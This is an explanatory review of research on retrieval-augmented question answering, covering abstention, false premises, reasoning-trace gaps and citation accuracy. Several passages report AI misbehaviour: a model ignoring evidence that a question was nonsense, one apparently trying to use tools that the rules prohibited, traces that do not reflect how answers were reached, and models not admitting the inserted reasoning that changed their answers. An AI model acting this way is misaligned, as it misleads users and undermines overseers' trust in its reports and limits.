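*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of sufficiency that researchers can apply without a reference answer. Documents are sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in them. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the 2017 passages about Hield are sufficient even though he has since left Sacramento. But the documents have to supply every link in the reasoning. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't sufficient to answer where Bob was born, unless the documents also say that his mother is Alice and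 that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

The researchers labelled 115 questions by hand and found sufficient documents for 63 of them. The table gives the results for four models from mid-2024.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
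| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

All four models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient documents, so they often noticed. But Claude still answered 19 of those 52 questions wrongly, compared with 2 of the 63 with sufficient documents. GPT-4o gave 8 wrong answers in each group, but it also answered 12 questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. It probably remembered or guessed most of those answers, so they are correct but not factually consistent. With so few questions, differences of 10 points between models mean little.

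Joren and colleagues labeled larger benchmarks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 questions. It rated the documents as insufficient for 55.4% of a sample of MuSiQue questions, even though MuSiQue supplies the gold passages. This supports the suspicion that some gold passages lack facts they should contain. But GPT-4o answered 61.4% of those questions correctly, and memory may not explain all of those answers, so Gemini may also have been too strict.

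A system that abstained whenever Gemini found the documents insufficient would lose all those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence estimate. With the same share of questions answered, this raised the proportion of correct answers by up to about 10 percentage points over confidence alone, depending on the model and the benchmark. It didn't help Gemma on MuSiQue. Like conformal filtering, the method withholds some answers to make the rest more reliable.

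Training a model to abstain was less successful. The team trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions after replacing a fifth of the reference answers with "I don't know". Its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59% to about 75%. When the training data had no "I don't know" answers, the model never abstained. The other training examples apparently taught it to answer every question, and the replacements only slightly reduced this effect.

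### Partial evidence

Partial evidence may be harder to handle than none, because it makes a guess seem reasonable. If a passage said only that Hield plays for a team in California, the model would have four NBA teams to choose from. *CLADE* (2026) tested small models on pages that give only this kind of category, not the specific answer, and on pages that don't address the question. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page didn't address them and 55.3% when it gave only the category. The rates were 45.0% and 18.1% for OLMo 2, and 75.0% and 43.3% for Granite.

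The questions partly explain those gaps, because the models also guessed more often on the category questions when they had no page. *CLADE* corrects for this by measuring how much each page raised abstention compared with no page. On average, a silent page raised it by 28.5 points and a page with the category raised it by 14.7.

The remaining gap of about 14 points is split roughly equally between wrong and correct answers, so a partial clue led to some good guesses as well as bad ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction removed almost all of the gap. These models all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

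### Wrong documents and false premises

*IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,000 questions built from recent Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite. The models were prompted to reply "I don't know" or "False premise question" where appropriate. Only 6.2% of the questions are multi-hop, so the results mostly concern single facts.

The table compares questions for which the search found every gold document with questions for which it missed at least one.

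| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7% → 55.4% | 15.5% → 18.1% | 1.8% → 26.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4% → 45.3% | 16.6% → 15.4% | 4.0% → 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.2% → 35.7% | 20.0% → 25.7% | 3.8% → 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% → 38.4% | 22.4% → 31.0% | 3.4% → 30.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7% → 29.7% | 20.3% → 18.3% | 10.0% → 52.0% |

Do and colleagues conclude that when a search fails, accuracy falls because models decline to answer, not because they make more things up. This is true of GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4.1 gave clearly more wrong answers. Even GPT-5 was less reliable when it did answer, with 25% of its attempts wrong when at least one document was missing, compared with about 16% when it had the right documents.

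In this test, a search that misses a gold document may still return enough evidence to answer the question. After such a miss, models correctly answered 40% to 54% of the questions that had valid premises and that they hadn't known the answer to without documents. Other pages in the collection probably contained many of those answers. The models may therefore have been more justified in answering than the table suggests.

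When Do and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more documents, both models declined fewer questions, so they gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones.

They also looked at questions that a model had answered correctly without documents but for which the search then failed. GPT-5 still answered 87.9% of these correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 68.9%. They take this as evidence that models can retain their own knowledge when the documents conflict with it, though a document other than the gold one may be irrelevant rather than conflicting. These correct answers aren't factually consistent if none of the documents supports them.

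Questions with false premises were harder. Software created them by changing a name, date, country or number. One asks which geological formation in Peru contains fossils of the species *Sinoeocrinus lui*, which the source didn't place in Peru. With search, GPT-5 identified 50.5% of the false premises, GPT-5 mini 35.0% and GPT-4.1 only 2.8%.

Do and colleagues conclude that models with built-in reasoning are more reliable, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 differ in many ways besides reasoning. On PFaithBench, Qwen3.6-27B abstained less with reasoning turned on. Reasoning may help a model reject a false premise but also make it too willing to answer when a passage is missing.

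### Questions that no search can answer

Newer models also struggle when a question has no answer. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) joins unanswerable questions to chains of Wikipedia links to make 889 multi-hop questions. Some have a false premise, some ask for something nobody can know, and some leave out necessary information. Ten models answered them with and without a search tool, which covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and allowed eight searches. The prompt didn't mention abstaining, and reasoning modes were off.

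A model succeeded if it declined, corrected the premise or asked for clarification, and identified the actual problem.

| Model | Success, no search | Success, with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% |
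| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |

Search lowered the success rate of nine of the ten models. Xie and colleagues conclude that search leads models to answer questions they had correctly refused more often than it corrects their failures. In one case, Kimi K2.5 was asked for the most valuable team in the league where Bo Jackson currently plays. Without search, it replied that Jackson had retired. With search, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for them, and answered the question.

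But much of the decline comes from runs that used all eight searches and then ended without an answer. With search, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16.2% of all runs but in about 36% of the runs it finished, slightly above its 34.4% without search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded in 32% of the runs it finished, compared with 31.6% without search. The finished runs may be the easier ones, so this doesn't prove that search did no harm, but it suggests that a simple change, such as requiring a final reply after the last search, might recover much of the loss. An empty reply is also less harmful than a false one, and both models gave far fewer false answers with search than without it.

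GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, so its result is easier to interpret. Search made 36% of its correct refusals wrong and corrected 10% of its other answers, for a net loss of about three points. Each model answered each question only once in each mode, so some of these changes are probably due to chance.

GPT-5.4's success rate depended heavily on which step in the chain was unanswerable. It was 38.5% when the last step was unanswerable, 16.7% when it was the first, and only 7.8% when it was in the middle. For example, a model may recognise that nobody knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics when the question asks for the host. It is more likely to miss this or keep searching when the question asks for the host country's official language, because identifying the host is then only the first step.

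Sometimes a model finds the evidence it needs to refuse a question and answers anyway. GPT-5.4 was asked when the scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica* first had a number-one pop hit. Its first search returned enough to show that the question made no sense. The model continued for another 15,248 tokens, connected Isaac Newton to Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of her song "Magic".

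These scores probably understate what the models can do. A manual check found faults in 9 of 89 sampled questions, and Xie and colleagues tested the models without reasoning or an instruction to abstain, both of which users can add. GPT-5 had both on the *IRB* questions and caught 50.5% of false premises, whereas GPT-5.4 had neither on Xie and colleagues' questions and caught 30.7%. The two sets of questions differ too much to show how large the effect is.

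In *VAKRA* (2026), another recent model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored even lower, with 2.4% on questions that were unanswerable because the rules prohibited the tools needed to answer them. This was apparently because it tried to answer anyway. The next-lowest models scored 3.7%. The evidence for these questions existed, so a model had to keep track of what it was allowed to look up as well as what it had found.

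## How can every step be supported and the answer still be wrong?

Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, was asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give* or *Moonstruck*. It wrote that *Moonstruck*'s director, Norman Jewison, was born in 1926, that *Please Give*'s director, Nicole Holofcener, was born in 1960, and that Jewison was therefore born first. The documents support all of this, but the model then answered *Please Give* instead of *Moonstruck*.

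*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to separate two properties of a reasoning trace. More searching or reasoning wouldn't have fixed this error, because the trace already contained the right answer.

### Local soundness and global sufficiency

A trace is locally sound if the documents and the earlier steps support every step that makes a claim. Headings, plans and restatements of the question don't count. For a response y whose trace has the steps s₁ to s_T, let ℓ be 1 for a supported step and 0 for an unsupported one. Then

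L(y) = ℓ(s₁) × ℓ(s₂) × … × ℓ(s_T)

so a single unsupported step makes L zero.

Global sufficiency combines two conditions. Alignment, A(y), is 1 if the trace works on what the question asks. Closure, C(y), is 1 if the trace's claims, taken as true, establish the submitted answer. Both have to hold:

G(y) = A(y) × C(y)

The *Moonstruck* response has L = 1, A = 1 and C = 0, so G = 0. Chu and colleagues call any response with L = 1 and G = 0 a case of the local-global gap. The reverse would happen if the trace had wrongly put Jewison's birth in 1966 and concluded that Holofcener was older. The answer *Please Give* would then follow from the trace, giving L = 0 and G = 1.

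### How often it happens

To study reasoning errors alone, Chu and colleagues needed questions whose documents allow exactly one answer. Two people screened 1,300 questions, a third settled their disagreements, and 866 questions remained. The reviewers rejected 345 of the 600 questions from MuSiQue, compared with 67 of 400 from HotpotQA and 22 of 300 from 2WikiMultihopQA. The most common reasons overall were ambiguous questions and facts that the documents never connect. This is stronger evidence of faults in MuSiQue than the verdicts of GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, because people reviewed the questions.

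Three open-weight models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral 3 8B) answered each question in numbered steps, with any built-in reasoning mode turned off. Two people labelled each of the 2,598 responses, and a third resolved disagreements.

| | Trace is globally sufficient | Trace is globally insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every step supported | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsupported step | 371 | 168 |

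The models answered 81.4% of the questions correctly. The 145 gap cases are only 5.6% of all responses but 46% of the globally insufficient ones. The answer was wrong in 132 of the gap cases, so more than a quarter of the 484 wrong answers followed a trace in which the documents supported every step.

The gap cases are of three types:

- **Wrong target (51 cases).** For the question about Buddy Hield's team, a trace might correctly work out where he went to college.
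- **Incomplete reasoning (25 cases).** The trace might name Hield as the MVP and stop, without giving his team.
- **Answer departs from the trace (69 cases).** The trace establishes the right answer and the model submits another, as with *Moonstruck*.

The gap may be smaller in stronger models. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the same responses, the average rate across the three benchmarks was 6.6% for Qwen3-8B and 3.0% for the larger Qwen3-32B. A reasoning mode might lower the rate further, but the study didn't test that or any leading model.

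### Why claim checkers miss these cases

Chu and colleagues then tested whether software checkers could find the gap cases. They set each checker's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the 1,914 reliable traces (those both locally sound and globally sufficient). The table shows the share of each kind of failure that each checker flagged.

| Checker | What it compares | Wrong target | Incomplete reasoning | Answer departs from trace | All gap cases | Traces with an unsupported step |
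|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | Documents and response | 9.8% | 20.0% | 8.7% | 11.0% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | Documents and response | 11.8% | 4.0% | 10.1% | 9.7% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | Documents and steps | 3.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 6.2% | 10.9% |
| Alignment judge | Question and trace | 66.7% | 60.0% | 17.4% | 42.1% | 51.8% |
| Closure check | Trace and answer | 13.7% | 64.0% | 56.5% | 42.8% | 13.7% |

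The first three checkers measure support from the documents, which these traces have. RAGAS and VeriScore also check the submitted answer, but they count it as only one claim among several. The *Moonstruck* response has five supported steps and one wrong answer, so its claim support would be about 83% (5/6). Reliable traces averaged only 92% with RAGAS, presumably because it rejects some claims that the documents do support. A threshold high enough to catch the *Moonstruck* response would therefore also flag many reliable traces.

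The alignment judge and the closure check do much better, but each still misses more than half of the gap cases and wrongly flags many reliable traces. At this threshold, the closure check finds 62 of the 145 gap cases and wrongly flags about 95 reliable traces.

Although it saw no documents, the alignment judge caught more of the traces with unsupported steps than RAGAS did. About a quarter of those traces were also on the wrong target, but that explains only part of the result.

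A simpler closure test is to give the model its finished trace and ask for the answer again. *TrAC* (2026) illustrates this with an algebra problem in which the trace reaches x − 2 = 8, so x is 10, but the model answers 8. When asked again, the model answers 10. The two answers differ, which reveals the error.

### Training on the links

Chu and colleagues also trained the three models to keep their documents, traces and answers connected, with a method called E-Closure. Suppose the documents report that Ada, who wrote a certain novel, was born in Paris, France, and the question asks for the author's country of birth. The training data contains variations on this:

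1. In an edited document, Ada was born in Berlin, Germany. The model should now prefer the step that mentions Berlin.
2. The question asks for the city instead of the country. The model should now prefer the trace that ends with Paris.
3. The trace says Berlin, Germany, but the documents still say Paris. The model should prefer the answer that matches the trace, "Germany".

For each variation, the training compares the log-probability of the right output with that of the alternative, averaged over tokens:

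margin = log-probability of right output − log-probability of alternative

The margin should be at least 0.5 both before and after the change, so a model that always prefers "France" fails one of the two tests. The table compares the results with those of ordinary fine-tuning on correct responses, averaged over the three models and three benchmarks.

| | Untuned | Ordinary fine-tuning | E-Closure |
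|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79.8% | 87.8% | 92.8% |
| Every step supported | 75.5% | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| Globally sufficient | 86.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Local-global gap | 5.4% | 10.7% | 6.2% |

Global sufficiency is a more useful measure here than the gap rate. Ordinary fine-tuning doubled the gap rate, but the share of globally insufficient traces rose only from 13.2% to 14.5%. Most of the increase in the gap rate probably comes from traces that used to be globally insufficient and have unsupported steps, and are now only globally insufficient. For the same reason, E-Closure made traces better overall even though its gap rate is slightly higher than that of the untuned models.

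The third variation might make a model less likely to recover from a bad step, because it rewards the model for following its trace even when the documents contradict it. The tests also used the same three benchmarks as the training, and GPT-5.6 Sol both built the training data and graded the results. People checked 90 responses per method and found 5 gap cases with E-Closure and 11 with ordinary fine-tuning. These counts agree with the automatic grades, but the sample is small.

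### LogicScore

In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models, including stronger ones, with a method called LogicScore. Each model writes a long answer with citations and then a short final answer. A language model splits the long answer into statements, and LogicScore then produces three scores.

**Completeness** is 1 if a chain of statements connects the benchmark's reference answer to something named in the question, and 0 otherwise. The search for this chain starts at the reference answer and works back towards the question, moving between statements that mention the same person or thing.

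**Essentiality** is the share of statements that belong to the chain:

essentiality = statements in the chain / all statements

It is 0 if there is no complete chain.

**Determinateness** is 1 if another model, given only the question and the long answer, arrives at the same short answer as the original model.

One question is who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme. The long answer identifies the guitarist as Steve Stevens, mentions one of his albums, and adds that Warner Bros. Records belongs to Warner Music Group. It never connects Stevens to Warner Bros. Records, so completeness and essentiality are both 0. A judge might still answer "Warner Music Group", because it is the only owner mentioned.

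The invented five-sentence answer about Hield, used earlier to compare scoring methods, scores better. Its two sentences on the MVP award and the Kings form a complete chain, so completeness is 1 and essentiality is 2/5, or 40%. The false sentence that the tournament takes place every summer lowers essentiality as much as the true one about the Bahamas, because neither is in the chain.

Yan and colleagues highlight Gemini 3 Pro, whose citations had a precision of 92.85% while its essentiality was 35.11%. The second figure doesn't match the paper's main results, which give 39.69% on HotpotQA, 38.98% on MuSiQue and 53.93% on 2WikiMultihopQA. In any case, it mixes two things, missing chains and extra statements. Dividing essentiality by completeness separates them, and gives the average share of statements in the chain for answers that have one. These are the results on MuSiQue:

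| Model | Completeness | Essentiality | Essentiality when a chain exists | Determinateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 63.9% | 27.1% | 42% | 89.7% |
| o3 | 60.8% | 37.3% | 61% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 27.3% | 45% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.2% | 39.0% | 66% | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.8% | 2.4% | 62% | 26.0% |

When Gemini's answers contained a complete reasoning chain, about two thirds of their statements were part of it. Missing chains contribute at least as much to its low essentiality on MuSiQue as unnecessary statements do.

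A chain can also be missing for reasons other than a gap in the reasoning. The search starts from the reference answer, so a model that gets the question wrong will usually score 0. So will a model that gives a sensible answer to a faulty question, and Chu and colleagues' screeners rejected more than half of their MuSiQue sample. But the search only matches shared names, so "Hield once scored 30 points against the Sacramento Kings" would complete the chain. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a complete chain doesn't prove the reasoning is valid.

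Determinateness comes closest to the *Moonstruck* problem. On MuSiQue, the second model reached a different short answer for 3.5% of o3's responses and 12.2% of GPT-5.1's. Some of these could be differences in wording or mistakes by the second model, but the results suggest that stronger models also sometimes submit answers that their explanations don't lead to.

### Is redundancy a reasoning error?

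If a trace establishes its answer, adding another supported statement doesn't by itself undo that, and both L and G stay at 1. Some extra statements are useful, such as a check that no other player shared the MVP award. The conciseness measure also has little to do with ability, since Llama 3.2 1B's rare complete answers were about as concise as Gemini's.

Essentiality also depends on the prompt. Asking Qwen3-235B to reason step by step raised its score on MuSiQue from 23.2% to 35.3%. Completeness rose as well, from 54.2% to 60.9%, but this increase accounts for less than half of the gain.

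Redundant steps make an answer take longer to check, and each additional claim could be one the documents don't support. Redundancy may also be a sign that the model is no longer working toward the answer, depending on where the irrelevant steps occur.

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, sorted traces by comparing the hops a model made with the hops the question needed. They counted a new hop only when the model moved to a new document. Their seven categories can all be applied to the question about Hield:

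| Number of hops | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| As needed | Every hop correct | Reads the tournament page, then Hield's page |
| As needed | Some hops wrong | Reads the tournament page, then another player's page |
| Too few | Every hop correct | Stops after naming Hield |
| Too few | Some hops wrong | Takes the MVP from another year's page and stops |
| Too many | Irrelevant hops after the needed ones | Finds the team, then reads about its arena |
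| Too many | Irrelevant hops before or among the needed ones | Reads about three other tournaments first |
| Any | Misread the question | Looks for the team that won the tournament |

They applied these labels by hand to answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on R1's output. The most persistent problem was taking too many hops. Wrong answers were more common when irrelevant hops came early in the trace than when they came at the end, probably because by then the model already has the information required to answer.

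They also marked a trace as "overthinking" if it included unnecessary details or checked the same thing more than twice. On MuSiQue, the rate ranged from 36.7% for Claude to 61.7% for the smaller Qwen 7B model.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that overthinking systematically causes wrong answers, and that it almost always does so on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. That can't be right for 2WikiMultihopQA, because the models overthought 19% to 41% of the questions but had near-perfect accuracy, so they must have answered most of the overthought questions correctly. The connection is more plausible on MuSiQue, but hard questions could cause both the overthinking and the wrong answers.

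The results suggest that models make more errors on longer chains, but the evidence is limited. For the smallest Llama model, the share of fully correct traces fell from 53% with two hops to 16% with three and 9% with four. Claude took irrelevant hops early in its reasoning on 45% of the four-hop questions. The published percentages are consistent with only 11 four-hop questions, so that 45% is probably five questions.

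### Do early errors spoil later steps?

A larger set of four-hop questions comes from Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*. Reviewers checked its 967 test questions, each of which comes with the four simpler questions it is made of and their answers. One of them breaks down like this:

1. Who wrote the play *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was his country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many different committees of three can a group of seven form? 35.
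4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

Omanic gives models no documents, so it tests memory and reasoning, not factual consistency, but it can show at which step their reasoning fails. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered 92% to 96% of the questions in each of the first three steps, but only 78% to 80% in the fourth.

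Mistakes carried over from earlier steps explain only a small part of the errors that Gu and colleagues found at the fourth step. They asked the later questions in two ways, once with the correct earlier answers filled in and once with the model's own. When models answered directly, without written reasoning, the error rate on the fourth step was 33.0% with their own earlier answers. Filling in the correct ones lowered it by 4.7 points, to about 28%.

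Gu and colleagues describe the fourth step as a bottleneck in combining several facts, but the fourth questions may simply be harder. Once the earlier answers are filled in, little is left to combine. The last question in the example needs one subtraction and the founding dates of Irish parties.

The 4.7 points could also understate how far errors spread in ordinary use. The main step-by-step scores come from questions with four options, which can help a model recover from an earlier mistake. If it decides that Shaw was British, for example, all four options will still be Irish parties.

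Knowing every fact was not enough to answer the full question. When models got all four simple questions right, they still answered the full question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Step-by-step prompting helped them combine the facts they knew, raising accuracy by 21.9 points to about 82%. It didn't make up for missing facts, and it didn't help at all when models got three of the four simple questions wrong.

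### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In Chu and colleagues' study, 2,114 answers were correct but only 1,914 traces were reliable. The documents allow only one answer, so a reliable trace should always reach it. About 200 of the correct answers, or 9.5%, therefore had flawed traces. By the same reasoning, about 35% of the traces with an unsupported step still ended in the right answer.

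*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels each step of a trace, found that a higher share of such traces, 49.5%, reached the correct answer. It describes two ways this happens. In one, the model ignores the documents at some step and uses a remembered fact that happens to agree with the reference. In the other, it makes a mistake, partly detects it, and later corrects its conclusion, leaving the bad steps in the trace. Self-correction is better, but a rule that fails any trace with an unsupported step treats both the same.

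All of these labels describe what the model wrote, which may not be how it reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared written steps with an internal signal of which answer a model favoured. In the most common type of mismatch, the signal had already settled on an answer while the model kept writing plausible steps. This type accounted for 37% to 75% of mismatches, depending on the model. Replacing the text of those steps hardly changed accuracy, while replacing other steps lowered it more.

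Reasoning traces can affect a model's answers, though. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting reasoning into their traces. When asked to explain the changes, the models did not mention the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

Chu and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how closely answers follow traces. They gave the untuned models the same documents with two different traces, the original and an edited one that led to a different answer. In about 75% of these pairs, the models preferred the answer that matched the trace both times. In the rest, they departed from the trace at least once, which may have been because the documents contradicted the edited trace or because the model already favoured another answer.

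## Do fluent answers with citations hide errors from readers?

There is good evidence that chatbots with live search often give fluent answers, with links, that are wrong or that the linked pages don't support. The evidence is thin on whether the fluency or the links make readers less likely to notice these errors. A direct test would show two groups of people the same wrong answer, with links for only one group, and count how many in each group catch the error. Two recent studies of people instead measured which answers users prefer, and which errors scientists notice with and without a checklist.

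### Chatbots on the day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots about news that was usually less than a day old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions from the latest articles on each of six BBC services, for a total of 2,100. Each question asks for one detail, such as a figure or the city that hosted a round of peace talks, so few should need facts from two articles.

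| Model | Correct | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash may have had a small advantage because it wrote the questions. No people answered them, so there is no human score for comparison.

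GPT-5 gave links more often than Grok 4 but made three times as many errors. Across the six models, the rank correlation between giving links and being right was 0.31, which is not statistically significant. But with only six models, the correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so a fairly strong relationship could still exist. Readers would also want to know whether a given chatbot is right more often when it provides a link than when it doesn't, which a correlation across models doesn't show.

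Accuracy was 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on the English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish ones, and every model did worst on Hindi. The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, so readers could not have spotted the errors from the writing. The chatbots seem to have had trouble finding Hindi sources, since they cited English Wikipedia more than any other site when answering in Hindi. BBC Hindi also carries more local news, which the chatbots found harder in every language. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages.

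Models scored much higher when they were given answer options. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 70% to 71% without them, depending on which LLM judge graded the answers. Without options, accuracy fell by 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 22 points for GPT-4o mini. People who ask chatbots about the news don't supply five options, so the lower figures are more realistic.

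### Wrong answers that match their source

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found no relevant information or not enough of it. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Answers in an unusable format made up 9.2%. In the remaining 19.3%, the chatbot made the error after the search, for example by overriding the evidence or attaching a fact to the wrong person.

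Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reasoning. That is probably right for these questions, although all three labelling models gave the same label to only 54.5% of the errors. But choosing a query and picking a source are partly the model's own work, as the paper acknowledges. A question about one detail also requires little reasoning once the right page is open, so the result doesn't conflict with the chemistry study, where models often failed to combine facts they had already found.

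The 32.7% are the errors a reader would have the most trouble catching. One Hindi question concerned India's share of the world's merchant sailors. The BBC Hindi article put it at 7%, but the chatbots answered from English-language shipping sites, which gave 10% to 12%. Such an answer is factually consistent with the page it cites but wrong for the question. A careful reader who follows the link will find the same figure the chatbot reported, and would need a second source to discover the problem.

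Something similar can happen with rules that change or vary by place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation around the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented the rules of one UK nation as if they applied in all four. An official page can fully support either kind of answer.

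### Questions with a mistake in them

Users also make mistakes in their questions, and a chatbot can answer as if the mistake were true. On four of the days, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in questions from the US and Canada service. These questions had a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer. One asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53%, but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform.

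Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions did far worse on these. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the possible range for the share of questions on which a user would get a wrong answer with no sign that it was wrong.

| Model | Correct | False premise flagged | Wrong with no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% | 0–30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% | 0–20% |
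| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% | 0–22% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% | 45–64% |

Claude answered more than half of the questions wrongly, but on at least 32% of all questions it flagged the false premise even though it chose a wrong option. Such an error is much less harmful than a confident wrong answer if the user can see the flag. GPT-5 gave no warning on 64% of the questions, and the paper counts all of these as invented answers that fit the false premise. Some of them could have been correct, so 64% is an upper limit on the share of invented answers.

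The test used only 100 English questions per model, and a language model wrote them to mislead. The results don't show how often ordinary users' mistakes would have the same effect.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A link can also lead to a real document that doesn't contain what the chatbot attributed to it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and computer code. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the chatbot must cite a source for its factual claims each time. Except for code, the checking works like this:

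1. A language model extracts the claims from each answer along with their references, and software samples up to five of them.
2. For each claim, the judge searches the web in up to five rounds and opens the full text of likely sources, including PDFs.
3. Software cuts this material down to the roughly 1,500 most relevant words.
4. The judge decides whether the reference exists with the right details, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

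In one case, a chatbot wrote that SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". It cited the right paper, but the questions in that paper must have answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error.

Search lowered the average failure rate for both models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without it:

| | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
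|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on law and for Claude on code, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The margins of error on the two differences are at least 3 and about 5 points.

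For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims whose reference is genuine but doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Reference wrong or invented | Genuine reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
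| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the GPT-5.2 errors that a reader could catch by looking up a title, but almost none of those that a reader could catch only by reading the paper. With search, Claude made fewer errors of both kinds. One reason may be that Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers. The models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may often have cited a paper without reading its full text.

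A true claim fails if its source doesn't support it, so none of these percentages is a rate of false statements. The judge also makes mistakes. On just over 120 claims, it agreed with two postgraduate students 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Checking those claims, which came from only ten answers, took around ten hours, and few readers would spend that long whether or not the answers were fluent.

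*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four search engines that wrote cited answers. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The engines whose answers human raters found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. This fits the idea that answers that seem useful can hide bad sourcing, but four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

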